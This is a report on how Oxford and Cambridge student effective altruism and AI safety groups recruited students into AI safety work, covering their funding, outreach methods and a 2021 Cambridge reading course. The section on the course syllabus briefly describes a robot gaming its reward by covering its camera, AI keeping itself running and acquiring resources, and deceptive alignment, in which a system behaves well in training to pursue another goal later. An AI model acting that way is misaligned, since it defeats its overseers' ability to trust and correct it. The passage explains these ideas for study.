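# Oxford and Cambridge student effective altruism groups as a route into AI safety work

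## The student groups at Oxford and Cambridge, and who paid for them

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good with money and careers. It took shape in Oxford around 2010, at first mainly to persuade people to give more to charities that fight global poverty and to choose those charities more carefully. Oxford and Cambridge both have EA student groups, which since the 2010s have also encouraged members to take up AI safety work, meaning paid or full-time research, policy or support work to reduce severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence.

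The argument that leads from effective altruism (EA) to AI safety starts with the idea that people who want their careers to do as much good as possible should compare problems before picking one. EA writers usually compare problems by how big they are, how few people already work on them, and how much one more person could achieve. Many in the movement also accept longtermism, the view that effects on future generations deserve great moral weight. If advanced AI killed everyone, or left people permanently unable to run their own affairs, those generations would be lost or harmed too, and in the 2010s very few people worked on preventing this. A student good at mathematics could therefore conclude that they would do more good working on AI safety than in medicine or banking.

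People dispute every step of this argument. A student may think the catastrophe improbable, doubt that anyone yet knows how to prevent it, or give distant generations little weight. Someone who expects dangerous AI within the next twenty years also has reason enough to work on it without accepting the whole argument or having any view about the far future. So effective altruism and AI safety are linked partly because of who organised first and who had money. Since 2022, both universities have also had groups for AI safety alone.

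### The Cambridge groups

EA Cambridge came first, and in 2020 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports local groups around the world, worked with it on an open hiring round for a paid organiser. The group also has a company, Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC. A CIC, or community interest company, is a British legal form for businesses with a social purpose, and it can employ people and hold grants more easily than a student society can. In 2021 EA Cambridge began a reading course called AGI Safety Fundamentals, which later passed to BlueDot Impact, now an international training organisation. By 2022 CEA was citing EA Cambridge as an example of a student group that had become a substantial organisation serving others.

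The Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI) covered more than AI. An existential risk is a threat that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and candidates include engineered pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI. CERI's summer research fellowship grew into a separate body, the Existential Risk Alliance (now called ERA), which narrowed its focus to AI. According to *Existential Risk Alliance*, an entry on Longterm Wiki, a website that copies funders' grant records, the fellowship received support in January 2023 and later a large grant for work on risks from advanced AI. ERA (2026) invited applications for its next round, a paid ten-week fellowship in Cambridge from January to March 2027. All three tracks were about AI: governance, technical governance and technical safety.

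The youngest of the Cambridge groups is the Cambridge AI Safety Hub (2023), or CAISH, which gave its founding date as September 2022 when it advertised for new leaders the following summer. CAISH wasn't quite an offshoot of EA Cambridge, but its introductory reading groups used the course that EA Cambridge had started. In its first year it also ran a research programme of supervised group projects. Open Philanthropy, the main funder of all these groups (since renamed Coefficient Giving), had meanwhile made a grant to Cambridge Effective Altruism for Cambridge AI Safety Labs, which would pair students with experienced supervisors for several weeks. These were probably the same programme. If so, the EA company held the money for CAISH's research projects, and the two groups were less separate in their finances than in their aims.

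The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) began by seeking leaders who could work either full-time or part-time, and has since become a small professional organisation. In *CAISH Full-Time Leadership*, an application form for a post starting around March 2025, it reported the equivalent of two full-time staff and sought a third. In July 2025 it was hiring a technical programme manager and described itself as part of Meridian Cambridge, which shares its name with the hub's shared office (Cambridge AI Safety Hub, 2025). CAISH was still active in 2026. In *Summer research fellowship for computer science students*, Dollman (2026) sought applicants for MARS, the hub's research mentorship programme, and signed as co-director. Cambridge SU, the students' union, listed CAISH that August.

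### The Oxford groups, and a tangle of names

EA Oxford developed in a similar way for a while. It had a CEA grant by 2021, and CEA's January 2022 survey of full-time organisers covered Oxford as well as Cambridge and Stanford. But it was still recognisably a student society. *Running EA Oxford Socials*, an organiser's undated account, covers board games, lightning talks and having vegan pizza ready before guests arrive.

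In January 2022 a few people founded a second Oxford group, for technical AI safety only. They explained their reasons that September in *Establishing Oxford’s AI Safety Student Group*. They had launched it as part of an AI group rather than an EA group, and thought this had worked well. Outreach to people interested in AI had reached far more technical students than earlier outreach to people interested in EA, and they found it "surprisingly easy" to interest these students in safety without appealing to EA or longtermism. The founders later added a note saying that they no longer endorsed everything in the post and had changed their objectives.

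In summer 2024 the Safety and Governance team of OxAI, Oxford's student AI society, left to become an independent organisation, the Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI). That team was probably the group founded in January 2022, but the evidence is circumstantial.

The founders' summary of their account mentions an "AI group" without naming it. Open Philanthropy gave Catherine Brewer £10,540 to support the "OxAI Safety Hub", a name that places a safety group within OxAI. The funder converted the sum to $11,622, or about $1.10 to the pound. In recent years sterling has been that weak only in the autumn of 2022, so the grant very likely dates from the months just after the founders published their account. Brewer later joined Open Philanthropy, whose staff profile, *Catherine Brewer*, describes the earlier role as student organiser for "Oxford's AI safety group", which suggests there was only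 one. The founders' plan also seems to have been passed on to later organisers. The founders ran talks, reading groups and supervised research projects they called Labs. *Mistakes I made running an AI safety student group*, by a student who led the Oxford group for a year, describes talks that fed into reading groups and labs, and admits that the student continued the previous year's plan "without much critical examination".

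However, Open Philanthropy described the OxAI Safety Hub as new about nine months after the January founding, and OAISI's short history of itself begins with the OxAI team and omits 2022. The founders gave a contact address at aisafetyhub.org, and there was also an organisation called AI Safety Hub, which Open Philanthropy funded as a new venture in AI safety movement-building under Julia Karbing. The shared name suggests a connection, but it doesn't establish whether the same people ran the Oxford students' group, the OxAI team and Karbing's organisation.

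Oxford most likely had one continuing student group for AI safety from 2022, which was part of OxAI until it left in 2024 under the name OAISI. It was continuous only in a loose sense, because student groups replace most of their leaders every year. When counting results, it is safest to treat the 2022 group's and OAISI's as one record and to keep AI Safety Hub's separate. OxAI continued after the split. Oxford SU still listed a Safety and Governance Lead among OxAI's officers in June 2025, so unless the listing was out of date, OxAI kept or revived the post after the team left.

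OAISI is much closer to a student society than CAISH is. In early 2026 its president, James Lester, was a master's student in economics, and the other committee members OAISI listed were a doctoral student, a recent graduate, an undergraduate adviser and a programme manager. The programme manager doesn't appear to be an Oxford student and may well be paid, though OAISI doesn't say so.

The student who wrote about the Oxford group's mistakes took the job of running it because nobody else seemed willing to. The group had recruited people who liked technical research, and when it needed new leaders, many of them thought organising was lower in status. The leader was left to handle posters, room bookings and attendance lists. This is one person's experience of one year, but it suggests why a group with no paid staff may keep few of the membership records needed to measure its results.

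### Who paid

CEA was paying local organisers before any of the AI safety groups existed. According to *EA Community Building Grants*, its Groups team set up the community building grants in 2018 to support part-time and full-time organisers. In 2021 CEA narrowed the scheme and named 17 "focus universities" to prioritise. The three British ones were Oxford, Cambridge and the London School of Economics. Of the 17, only Oxford, Cambridge, Harvard and Stanford already had a grant.

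CEA chose the universities mainly for their record of producing very influential graduates, such as Nobel prize winners, politicians and major philanthropists. It also gave some weight to university rankings, the growing influence of the region, and the local group's record and plans. It would judge applications by how engaged or promising the members already were and by the chances of producing more people like them. AI safety was not among these criteria. In 2021 CEA was paying to produce committed effective altruists at universities whose graduates tend to become influential, whether or not they went on to work on AI.

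The choice also makes the groups' results harder to judge. If funders pick two universities because their graduates do remarkable things anyway, those graduates' achievements are weak evidence that the groups had much effect.

In 2022 CEA ended its focus-university programme. The Groups team had been trying to serve new university groups, advanced ones, and city and national groups at the same time, and thought it had served the advanced ones least well. Full-time organisers at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford had rated CEA's support at 4.2 out of 7 on average, against 5.1 for support from elsewhere, although CEA warned that it had split its own services into finer items, which may have lowered its average. Some of its university staff were also interested in direct AI safety field-building, which meant recruiting and supporting people specifically for that field, and CEA thought this work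 would be better done outside the Groups team.

It sent organisers to Open Philanthropy, which had launched two schemes partly as replacements. The University Organizer Fellowship would pay part-time and full-time organisers at any university and cover their groups' expenses. It was open to groups focused on effective altruism, longtermism, rationality "or other relevant topics", so a group working only on AI safety could qualify. The smaller Century Fellowship offered selected people early in their careers two years of support, with more than $100,000 a year in funding. Karbing directed AI Safety Hub as a Century Fellow.

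The EA Infrastructure Fund, which CEA had asked to take on groups outside CEA's own scheme, was another source of funding. Its *September-December 2021* report lists 68 grants worth $2,445,941 in those four months. The fund accepted an unusually high 78.5 per cent of applications, which it attributed mostly to the number that came from EA university groups. A $200,000 grant to Cambridge in October 2021 would fall in this round, but it is unconfirmed. Under CEA's division of labour, CEA was responsible for funding Cambridge, but by then EA Cambridge was doing much more than running a local group, and the fund could have paid for that other work.

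Much of this money came from Open Philanthropy. It gave the Infrastructure Fund $4,929,000 to pass on to others, having already supported the fund in February 2022. It also gave £584,685 towards CEA's Groups team, following a grant in June 2023. An organiser with a grant from the Infrastructure Fund or CEA in those years may have been funded indirectly by Open Philanthropy.

Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge AI Safety Hub Operating Costs* describes a direct grant to CAISH for events, fellowships, retreats and staff salaries. The direct grants to OAISI pay for desks in a shared office. They appear in the records of Good Ventures, the foundation whose money Open Philanthropy mostly directs. For comparison, the table also includes an Oxford research mentorship programme described in Longterm Wiki's *Future Impact Group*.

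| Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| OxAI Safety Hub, through Catherine Brewer | £10,540 | Support for a new Oxford group | Open Philanthropy |
| Cambridge Effective Altruism | £21,200 | Cambridge AI Safety Labs | Open Philanthropy |
| CAISH | £164,884 | Programmes, events, salaries | Open Philanthropy |
| OAISI | £23,575 | Shared office fees | Good Ventures |
| AI Safety Hub | $203,959 | Start-up costs and contractors | Open Philanthropy |
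| ERA | £611,738 | Summer research fellowship | Longterm Wiki |
| Future Impact Group | $219,133 | Research mentorship | Longterm Wiki |

The first four rows, the ones closest to ordinary students, total about £220,000, three-quarters of which went to CAISH. ERA's fellowship received nearly three times as much as those four combined. These sums exclude any money individual organisers received through the University Organizer Fellowship or CEA's grants, so dividing them by the number of recruits would understate the cost per recruit.

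The Oxford group's founders were pleased to have launched outside EA, yet Open Philanthropy filed the OxAI Safety Hub grant under growing the EA community. It filed the CAISH and OAISI grants under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", where "capacity building" means increasing the number and ability of people who work on a problem. The Oxford group was independent of EA in how it presented itself to students, but much less so in its funding.

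By 2026 the community building grants supported only city and national groups, and CEA had begun to hand evaluation of the grants to EA Funds, which also runs the Infrastructure Fund. It is uncertain whether EA Oxford or EA Cambridge still has a full-time organiser.

### What counts as a move into safety work

In this report, "British student" means a student at a British university, whatever their nationality, except where a source records nationality. Taking part in a Cambridge programme does not by itself make someone a British student. Dollman's notice seeking MARS applicants went to computer science students at the University of Florida, and CAISH and ERA both recruit well beyond the University of Cambridge. A programme's total intake can therefore be much larger than the number of British students in it.

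A student counts as having moved into safety work if they took up AI safety work, as defined at the start, after contact with one of the groups. A doctorate on an AI safety problem counts because it is full-time research, and Brewer's job in AI governance and policy at Open Philanthropy counts because grant-making is support work. Finishing a reading course doesn't count, and neither does saying in a survey that one intends to change career.

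Some cases are borderline. ERA's fellows are paid, so they technically meet the definition for ten weeks, and anyone who includes them in a count should say so. A graduate whom CAISH hires to run its courses also qualifies, so the groups can raise their own counts by employing their members. One member of OAISI's committee is a doctoral student with several earlier AI research projects. If he was already doing safety research when he found the group, he counts as working in the field, but the group didn't bring him into it.

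Even when a student clearly moves from a group into AI safety work, the group may not have caused the move. A group's counterfactual effect is the difference it made compared with what would have happened without it, and a student who joins EA Oxford in October and a safety laboratory three years later might have reached the laboratory anyway. Lester's path shows how hard it is to assign credit. He studied economics at Cambridge, where he became concerned about extreme AI risks through the EA community in 2022, held an ERA fellowship in 2024, and then led OAISI. Three organisations could each include him in their records, so adding those records together would count him three times.

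## How the effective altruism groups led students to AI safety

Organisers at EA Oxford and EA Cambridge usually tried to interest students in how to do good with a career before introducing AI safety as one of several possible answers. Organisers call this sequence a funnel because many people enter and few reach the end. The descriptions below come from different years, and few students took every step.

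### From the freshers' fair to the weekly seminar

The groups reached the most students at the freshers' fair, where student societies recruit at the start of the academic year. In autumn 2018 EA Oxford collected about 2,500 sign-ups there. According to *Optimizing Activities Fairs*, written by one of the group's organisers, EA Oxford paid about £400 extra for a stall six tables long, the largest at the fair. Volunteers asked everyone who passed if they wanted to make the world a better place or do good with their career, and pushed a laptop with a sign-up form towards anyone who seemed interested. The organiser advised spending at most a minute on each person and suggested a script that doesn't mention AI.

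Signing up was a small commitment. The organiser expected many people to unsubscribe after the first email, and wanted the names mainly to fill an introductory event the following week and to arrange months of one-to-one conversations. Volunteers kept a separate form for people who already knew about effective altruism, since these might be the most valuable people they met all day. Later attendance was clearly far smaller. In *Running EA Oxford Socials*, the organiser recalls 15 to 20 people at a typical weekly social, about five of whom came almost every time. Those figures are from another period, so they don't give a conversion rate.

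The one-to-one talk came next, over coffee or on a walk. Huw Thomas wrote EA Oxford's guide to these talks. The first talk took about half an hour and was mainly meant to offer a friendly face. Later "mentor" talks ran to an hour or more, and the organiser used them to find out which arguments a member hadn't yet met and to suggest reading. Active members could expect an invitation about once a term, and keen ones twice as often. Thomas advised putting already engaged people first, because getting a few people all the way through the funnel mattered more than moving everybody along by one step.

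Students could come across AI safety here through a book. EA Oxford usually offered to lend them one of six books, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which is about the dangers of machines more capable than people. The group didn't much mind whether the books came back, because Thomas thought having someone read a book was worth far more than the price of a copy. AI could also come up indirectly, through questions such as one he suggested about how important it is to help people alive today rather than people not yet born. A student who gives future people great weight has accepted a large part of the longtermist case for AI safety. Thomas's list of follow-up reading has two items on global health, six on animals and seven on existential risk and the long-term future, of which only one is specifically about AI.

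Students could also apply for an introductory "fellowship", an unpaid reading and discussion course. *Introductory fellowship*, a wiki entry, gives the usual format as six to ten weeks in groups of three to ten. EA Cambridge has run a six-week version in which three to seven students met for 90 minutes a week with an experienced facilitator. AI safety was a set part of the syllabus. *Effective Altruism Oxford's Arete Fellowship*, a notice on the website of the university's Mathematical Institute, lists it alongside effective charities, the moral status of animals and future generations, and high-impact careers. In the programme that EA Cambridge advertised for autumn 2025, students first discuss how much some ways of helping outperform others and how widely to extend their concern. The fourth week covers what the future could hold, and the fifth, called "Smarter than Us", is almost certainly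 about AI.

That autumn, CEA was testing a new version of the course with about 200 students at six universities, including Oxford and Cambridge (CEA 2020). Thomas and James Aung, another Oxford organiser, had helped to revise it. EA Oxford's more advanced In-Depth Fellowship had 179 participants over the year, some of whom may not have been Oxford students. CEA put the average completion rate for fellowships that began in early 2021 at about 81 per cent. But organisers have estimated that only 2 to 10 per cent of those who start an introductory fellowship go on to engage with effective altruism.

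Students who continued encountered AI safety more directly. EA Cambridge's In Depth Fellowship covered career planning and the risk of human extinction this century, and let participants choose some of their topics. Some organisers also ran courses on a single cause. Lewis Hammond and Ondrej Bajgar offered introductory AI safety workshops in Oxford, and AGI Safety Fundamentals began as such a course in Cambridge.

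### Retreats, committees and summers

Retreats and conferences brought students together with people who already worked on these problems. Students can get into EAGx conferences, which are regional effective altruism events, without much difficulty. *Uni Groups Team's Quick takes*, from CEA, gives an acceptance rate of about 82 per cent for undergraduates across 2024 and 2025, and 76 per cent for those applying for the first time. The jobs board listing for *EAGxOxford 2026* gives its purposes as deeper engagement with effective altruism, building skills and learning about important causes. A student could easily also attend the *2026 Global Challenges Project Workshop* in Oxford, which, unlike the conference, is openly about AI. Kairos, an organisation that supports AI safety student groups, runs the workshop, and the same jobs board lists it under AI safety and policy.

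In summer 2021 CEA also held a UK retreat for group leaders, and paid would-be organisers to spend eight weeks learning the work and planning for their groups. According to *Many groups metrics have grown by 100% to 400%*, CEA ran these programmes to attract more applicants for its organiser grants.

Students could also become more involved by joining the committee. EA Cambridge at one time had a formal committee of more than 40, which let it run about eight events a week. One organiser guessed that between a tenth and a fifth of committee members became deeply committed to effective altruism. Oxford organisers preferred a looser arrangement, and suspected that formal posts attracted people who would do menial jobs for the title.

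Organising can become a career. CEA's *Meet the team* lists former organisers from both cities among its staff in 2026, including James Lester, who led OAISI and now helps develop CEA's support for groups at top universities. His job is in effective altruism generally, so it wouldn't count as AI safety work by itself.

The last step was a paid summer of research or a grant. The best account of someone following the whole route comes from Asya, who works on capacity-building at Coefficient Giving and collected career stories from people in the field. It describes Catherine, very probably the former Oxford organiser Catherine Brewer. She had found 80,000 Hours, an EA careers organisation, before university. At Oxford she went to the EA group's events, helped to run some of its programmes, and made friends who cared about AI safety. She argued with them a lot and became interested. Someone from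 the group told her to apply to CERI's summer fellowship in Cambridge, which she spent thinking about AI safety. A fellowship at GovAI, an AI governance institute, helped her even more, and she applied to Open Philanthropy as she was graduating.

Catherine was influenced by arguing with friends and being told to apply for something, which attendance figures probably wouldn't have recorded. The syllabus played little part. She was also partly persuaded before she arrived, so the group may have influenced which problem she worked on more than whether she wanted this kind of career.

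### The multiplier argument

Many organisers could have been studying AI safety themselves, but they recruited others because of the multiplier argument. Asya's version is roughly that if you spend a little time getting an equally talented friend to do useful work for the rest of their life, instead of spending that time on the work yourself, and then do such work too, you achieve almost twice what you would have alone.

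A year spent recruiting can be worth more than a year of direct work, even if the organiser will probably fail to recruit anyone. If a career lasts 40 years, a 5 per cent chance of bringing in one equally able person for life is worth two years of work on average.

All this assumes that organisers can change what other people do with their careers, and that doing so is worth at least as much as the work the organisers could have done instead.

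Asya thinks there is strong evidence that people can be influenced, and cites career stories like Catherine's and a 2023 survey in which a quarter of respondents listed a university group among their four main influences. But the stories and the survey draw on people who are in the field or likely to enter it, and leave out the students whom the groups failed to influence.

CEA's 2020 review is more useful here because it started with group members. CEA surveyed 145 members of ten groups that had received major grants in 2019, and judged that 86 had taken significant action based on a good understanding of effective altruism. It estimated that the group's effect was weak for 64 of them, moderate for 19 and strong for three. The strong cases made up only 2 per cent of the sample, even though those who responded were probably keener than average. Fewer people responded than CEA expected, the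 members were working on many different causes, and CEA was assessing its own grants.

Three strong cases might still be enough to justify the grants. CEA made its grants for a year at a time, so ten grants paid for at most about ten years of organising per full-time post. If each of the three people had gained a 40-year career in the field because of the groups, that would have added 120 years of work. If the groups had only made each career ten percentage points more likely, the expected gain would have been 12 years, slightly more than the time spent organising, before counting the weaker cases. CEA's own example of a strong case is a technical researcher who made friends at a group retreat, went on to technical workshops and careers coaching, and thought that all this had made working in the field "more likely". The gain depends almost entirely on how much more likely the groups made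 such careers, which organisers can't tell from watching someone progress. Their documents are good evidence of what they did and hoped for, but not of what would have happened without the groups.

Whether the organisers' own work would have been worth more than organising depends on who they are. A second-year undergraduate isn't usually giving up a research post, but may be giving up study that would make them a better researcher. Buck Shlegeris, then a manager of the EA Infrastructure Fund and chief technology officer of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote a memo that CEA quoted when it advertised for campus organisers. He thought there was an 80 per cent chance that students should spend at least a full-time year of their degree organising if they could do the work, didn't hate it, and attended a suitable university with too few organisers.

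The comparison is harder for people already qualified to work on AI safety. Asya thinks many new recruits to technical and policy organisations would achieve more by founding or helping to lead a capacity-building organisation, but admits having no rigorous way to compare the two. Asya also thinks opportunities for funding technical research look much better than they did in 2021, which somewhat weakens the case for recruiting.

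CEA acknowledged that anyone who expects a pivotal moment within five to ten years might doubt that outreach to talented people would produce results in time. An undergraduate may need several years of training before doing useful research, so the multiplier argument looks weaker to people who think AI is most urgent, unless recruits can contribute quickly.

I find the argument's conclusion plausible for students with a real gift for organising, and much less so as general advice.

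### Why recruit at Oxford and Cambridge

Claire Zabel, who had granted tens of millions of dollars to build the EA movement, told CEA that top universities "may be the single best overall situation" for recruitment. She argued that nowhere else brings together so many gifted and soon-to-be influential people for so long, at the age when they take on new values and career plans. CEA added that university is the last time most people seriously consider many different careers.

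CEA hoped each campus centre would help at least eight people a year begin a career on one of the world's most important problems. It thought the top campuses were already helping eight to ten, including people who would have begun such careers anyway, and expected that excluding those people would cut the impact "several-fold". A threefold cut would leave about three people a year across all causes, not only AI safety. CEA later named Cambridge's group in 2021 as one of the standout groups it wanted others to match.

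Several readers of CEA's advertisement doubted that selective universities deserved so much attention. One pointed out that a university can be excellent in computer science and mediocre in everything else, and another that about a third of Nobel prizes had gone to people whose first degrees came from outside the global top 100. The reply was that the concentration of promising students matters more than their total number. That is a fair point about time, since an organiser who can hold only a few hundred conversations a year will want to hold them where such students are easiest to find.

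Warwick is an awkward case for the strategy. *OllieBase's Quick takes* lists what former members of Warwick's EA group went on to do, and describes the university as barely among the top ten in Britain. The alumni included a research scholar in AI governance, a doctoral student working on AI alignment and someone in a senior operations role at an AI company. OllieBase claimed only that the group was possibly part of the reason. The list leaves out members who did something else, so it can't show that Warwick did as well as Oxford or Cambridge, but it does show that an organiser who ignored Warwick would have missed some good people.

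### Objections to the persuasion

CEA told a questioner that its guiding aim was to create as many "highly-engaged EAs" as possible for each full-time member of staff. CEA used the term for people who understood the principles, reasoned well and were taking significant action as a result, such as changing their career plans. A student who thought hard about effective altruism and rejected it would not count towards that total. Such a target gives organisers a reason to put pressure on students, so members have reason to wonder whether organisers are friendly to them only because they are useful.

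Thomas warned, "Do be careful about lecturing at people and pushing ideas," and preferred open questions to argument. He suggested sending members who were interested in one cause something on another as well. Flídr and Aung, drawing on their experience running the Harvard and Oxford groups, likewise told organisers to point people towards good material rather than teach it themselves.

Questions can also steer people. Thomas expected most members at this stage to accept the case for global health, and described animal welfare and the long-term future as common "sticking points". The organiser was supposed to find arguments a member hadn't considered and nudge them towards those. In practice, that would usually have meant moving people away from global health, even if the organiser never said which cause was best. Thomas also advised busy organisers to concentrate on whoever seemed most promising,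 which is sensible when time is short but means sorting people by their likely value.

One reader of his guide admitted finding it hard to build enough rapport for people to push back, for example with someone who had worked towards a particular job for years and then heard that effective altruists didn't think it did much good. Another reader, Max, thought that collecting as many email addresses as possible at the freshers' fair might seem unfriendly. The Oxford organiser agreed that this was a drawback, but thought it was probably worth doing anyway.

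EA Cambridge acknowledged in *What We Do* that members might feel overwhelmed, anxious or unwelcome. It had written community guidelines but said these were unlikely to be enough, and it also offered an anonymous way to get in touch.

The Oxford student newspaper Cherwell has published a critical first-person account of Leaf, a programme for teenagers with links to effective altruism. The writer, a former participant who appears in Leaf's promotional video, was struck by its "earnest, secular dedication to producing the most good", noted that it now advertises the universities its alumni attend, and described participants as being "inducted" into the movement's way of thinking. Leaf is separate from EA Oxford, so the account isn't direct evidence about the student group. Published complaints from members of the Oxford and Cambridge groups who felt pushed towards AI safety are hard to find,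 which may mean that few felt that way or that those who did stopped coming.

### What the groups do now

EA Cambridge still offers most of the old steps. In autumn 2025 it advertised weekly talks with dinner, discussion groups, career chats and Saturday coworking at the Meridian office. Its introductory fellowship now includes a research project with one-to-one mentoring. Students present their projects at a poster conference the following term and can compete for a £2,000 prize. They try research much earlier than students did on the old course, though their projects don't have to be about AI.

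EA Oxford's Arete Fellowship is a conventional six-week seminar. The Mathematical Institute posted the notice for it in January 2026, although a date in the text fits 2025 better. EA Oxford's events page lists talks on animal sentience and effective charity, so its programme still covers subjects other than AI. In autumn 2025, Oxford students could also apply to Research Impact Oxford, an eight-week programme for beginners. According to its listing, *Fellows*, the programme offers small-team projects with mentors in AI governance, technical AI safety, global health, biosecurity and animal welfare.

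CEA has returned to giving selected universities extra help. Its pilot programme, which began in 2024, includes Oxford and Cambridge. It aims, much as before, for at least eight highly engaged people from each graduating class, working on causes "from AI safety to animal welfare to global development". In *Building sustainable momentum*, its report on 2025, CEA said it had revived several groups at the pilot universities, including Stanford's.

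## The Cambridge reading course: design and participant survey, 2020 to 2021

In 2020, the only regular local event for Cambridge students who wanted to learn about AI safety was a group that met to discuss a paper or blog post. Nobody had made clear whether newcomers needed to know machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. Keen people came, couldn't follow the discussion and stopped coming. Experienced members kept explaining the same basic ideas and learned little themselves. Even the regulars had large gaps in their knowledge, because the readings followed no particular order.

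Learning alone wasn't much easier. Beginners were usually told to read the Alignment Forum, a website for research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), but they couldn't easily tell the important posts from half-formed ideas. They were also told to talk to a researcher, which took up the researcher's time and favoured people confident enough to ask basic questions.

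In November 2020, Dewi Erwan of EA Cambridge discussed the problem with Richard Ngo, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, who offered to put together a curriculum. Ngo had studied at both Oxford and Cambridge and had worked as an engineer on the safety team at the AI company DeepMind, according to 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him in 2022. He left his doctorate in 2021 to join OpenAI, another AI company, but kept revising the course.

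In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), an interview on the AXRP podcast, Ngo complained that few explanations of alignment were short, accessible and convincing to people who knew machine learning. He thought Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, one of the books EA Oxford lent to students, didn't engage with machine learning at all. He had written a series of essays, *AGI Safety from First Principles*, to help fill that gap. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle a wide range of tasks, including ones it wasn't trained for.

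He didn't have time to write much new material for the course, so he chose existing papers, posts and lectures and put them in order. He took the format from the introductory fellowships that EA groups were already running. In November 2021, the founder of RAISE, an earlier and unsuccessful attempt at an AI safety course, compared the two projects and concluded that Cambridge's main advantage was its use of existing material, rather than money or senior staff. RAISE had tried to write its own material, which was far more work.

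### The pilot and the summer round

Ten leaders of local AI safety groups around the world tried the first version of the course between January and March 2021. They met for seven weeks in two discussion cohorts of five. Ngo led one and the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger led the other. The organisers wanted to test the readings and train people to lead later cohorts. All ten participants already ran AI safety groups, so the pilot couldn't show whether the course would bring new people into the field.

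Ngo then revised the curriculum substantially, and EA Cambridge opened applications for a second round in late May. Erwan expected about 50 applications, but the group received several times as many. His retrospective gives the total as 268 in one place and 258 in another, while the man who had run the old discussion group, later a co-founder of BlueDot Impact, remembered it as 230. Erwan thought lockdowns might have contributed to the demand, since people stuck at home were more interested in online courses.

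The organisers advertised on AI safety mailing lists and through the channels EA groups used to talk to one another, so most applicants had probably already heard of AI safety. They accepted 168 people, a little under two-thirds of applicants, based on how well they fitted the intended audience and how many facilitators were available. Erwan suspected that they had rejected many good applicants. The application questions were vague, such as what people would like to learn about AI safety, and some applicants answered at length while others wrote a sentence.

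The organisers put people with similar knowledge together to avoid repeating the old group's mistake. They ranked participants by their apparent knowledge of AI safety and machine learning and by career stage. They then divided the ranked list into consecutive sets of 15 and gave each set three facilitators of roughly the same level. A scheduling program searched for three weekly times that would split each set into three cohorts of five.

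The course had a sensible design but ran into some silly problems. The online form for collecting participants' availability didn't work properly in India and confused people in other distant time zones about which day they were filling in. Some cohorts did well, but a few gradually lost all their members.

Each cohort met online for an hour and a half a week over seven weeks, with about two hours of reading before each meeting. Ngo gave an opening talk for people new to machine learning. Participants could then spend about ten hours over four weeks on a project of their own. Many who tried one wanted more time, a collaborator or more help from an expert. The organisers didn't settle how the projects would work until around the sixth week, and they scheduled a talk on how research leads to practical results near the end of the project period, too late for most people to use it.

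Most of the 28 facilitators knew only a little more than their participants. By the organisers' rough classification, 11 had the machine-learning knowledge of a computer science undergraduate, and four had a doctorate in the subject or worked in it professionally. Those who returned a feedback form had read about two-thirds of the core readings before the course began. The course used discussions partly because experts were scarce, and a facilitator who has read most of the syllabus can lead a useful discussion without being able to give a lecture.

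Participants who answered the feedback survey rated their facilitators 8.4 out of 10 on average and the discussions 7.8. They rated the written exercises 5.7, largely because facilitators rarely brought them up. Several people valued having to do the reading before each weekly meeting, and others valued the company of people who didn't treat the subject as science fiction. The organisers might have done more to help participants get to know each other. They held only two socials, with about ten people at each. They also used a free program to pair people up for conversations, but it could match only 24 of the roughly 200 people involved. Erwan thought the paid version's price of $479 a month was ridiculous.

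### What the participants read

Ngo published a new version of the curriculum in October 2021, for the round that began the following January. *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, an unsigned and undated adaptation of the Cambridge syllabus, is probably closer to what people read that summer. It requires a reading on whether humans will build AI that pursues goals. A pilot participant noticed that Ngo had made that reading optional in October, so the adaptation must be based on an earlier version. The adapter may have made other changes, but the two syllabuses cover much the same topics in much the same order.

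They begin with what AGI would be and why anyone might build it. Both include *The Bitter Lesson*, in which the AI pioneer Rich Sutton argues that general methods using a lot of computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of a problem. Ngo concluded from this that if people build AGI by running a general learning method on enormous computers, they may know very little about how it thinks.

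The second week covers the central argument, that such a system might have the wrong goals. Developers can train an AI with a reward function, a rule that scores what it does. It is difficult to write a rule that rewards exactly what they want, and this is the problem of outer alignment. A cleaning robot that earns points when its camera detects no dirt could score well by covering the camera. Inner alignment is a separate problem, because a system trained with a perfectly good rule may still learn a different goal that happened to score well in training. For example, if the exit was green in every practice maze, the system may have learned to look for green things rather than exits. The next step is Bostrom's argument that almost any goal gives a capable system reason to keep itself running and acquire resources, because these help with nearly everything else.

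The argument also depends on the AI having goals. The pilot participant admitted never having considered that AGI might not pursue goals until one of Ngo's essays raised the possibility, and pointed out that the October readings now assumed it would. Ngo agreed that this was a gap and replaced one of the readings with one by Joe Carlsmith that argues the point. It is a little alarming that someone could lead an AI safety group without noticing this premise, but it is also good evidence that the essay taught them something.

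Participants then looked at how misaligned AI might cause a catastrophe. One possibility is deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training so that it can pursue a different goal later. One exercise in the adapted list is to explain what stops profit-seeking companies from doing catastrophic harm, and which of those restraints would work on an influence-seeking AI. Another is to identify the most likely ways in which the prediction of world-changing AGI could be wrong. If the Cambridge cohorts had this second exercise, many participants probably skipped it, since few did any of the exercises.

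About half of the course covered possible solutions. AI systems can learn from people by imitating them, by getting their feedback, or by inferring what they want from how they act. These methods get harder to use when a task is too complicated for a person to judge. Participants therefore read about breaking a large task into parts that people can check, and about a proposal called debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a human decides which is right. They also read about interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a trained network, and about efforts to describe intelligent agents mathematically.

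The course ended with governance, meaning the laws, institutions and agreements that might control AI. In summer 2021, participants mainly interested in governance followed an alternative curriculum for the last three weeks. The organisers replaced this with a full course for 2022, which *AI Governance Course* describes as eight weeks of reading and discussion followed by a four-week project.

Many participants finished the summer still confused about inner and outer alignment and about the proposals for breaking up tasks and for debate, which together made up most of the course's technical core. Some also found the readings too philosophical and wanted more about current machine learning. One thought the governance readings repeated people's intuitions and open questions without conveying much knowledge. These results are unsurprising after seven discussions. The course was an introduction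 to the field, and most people would need a good deal more training before they could work in it.

### Who took part, and who answered the survey

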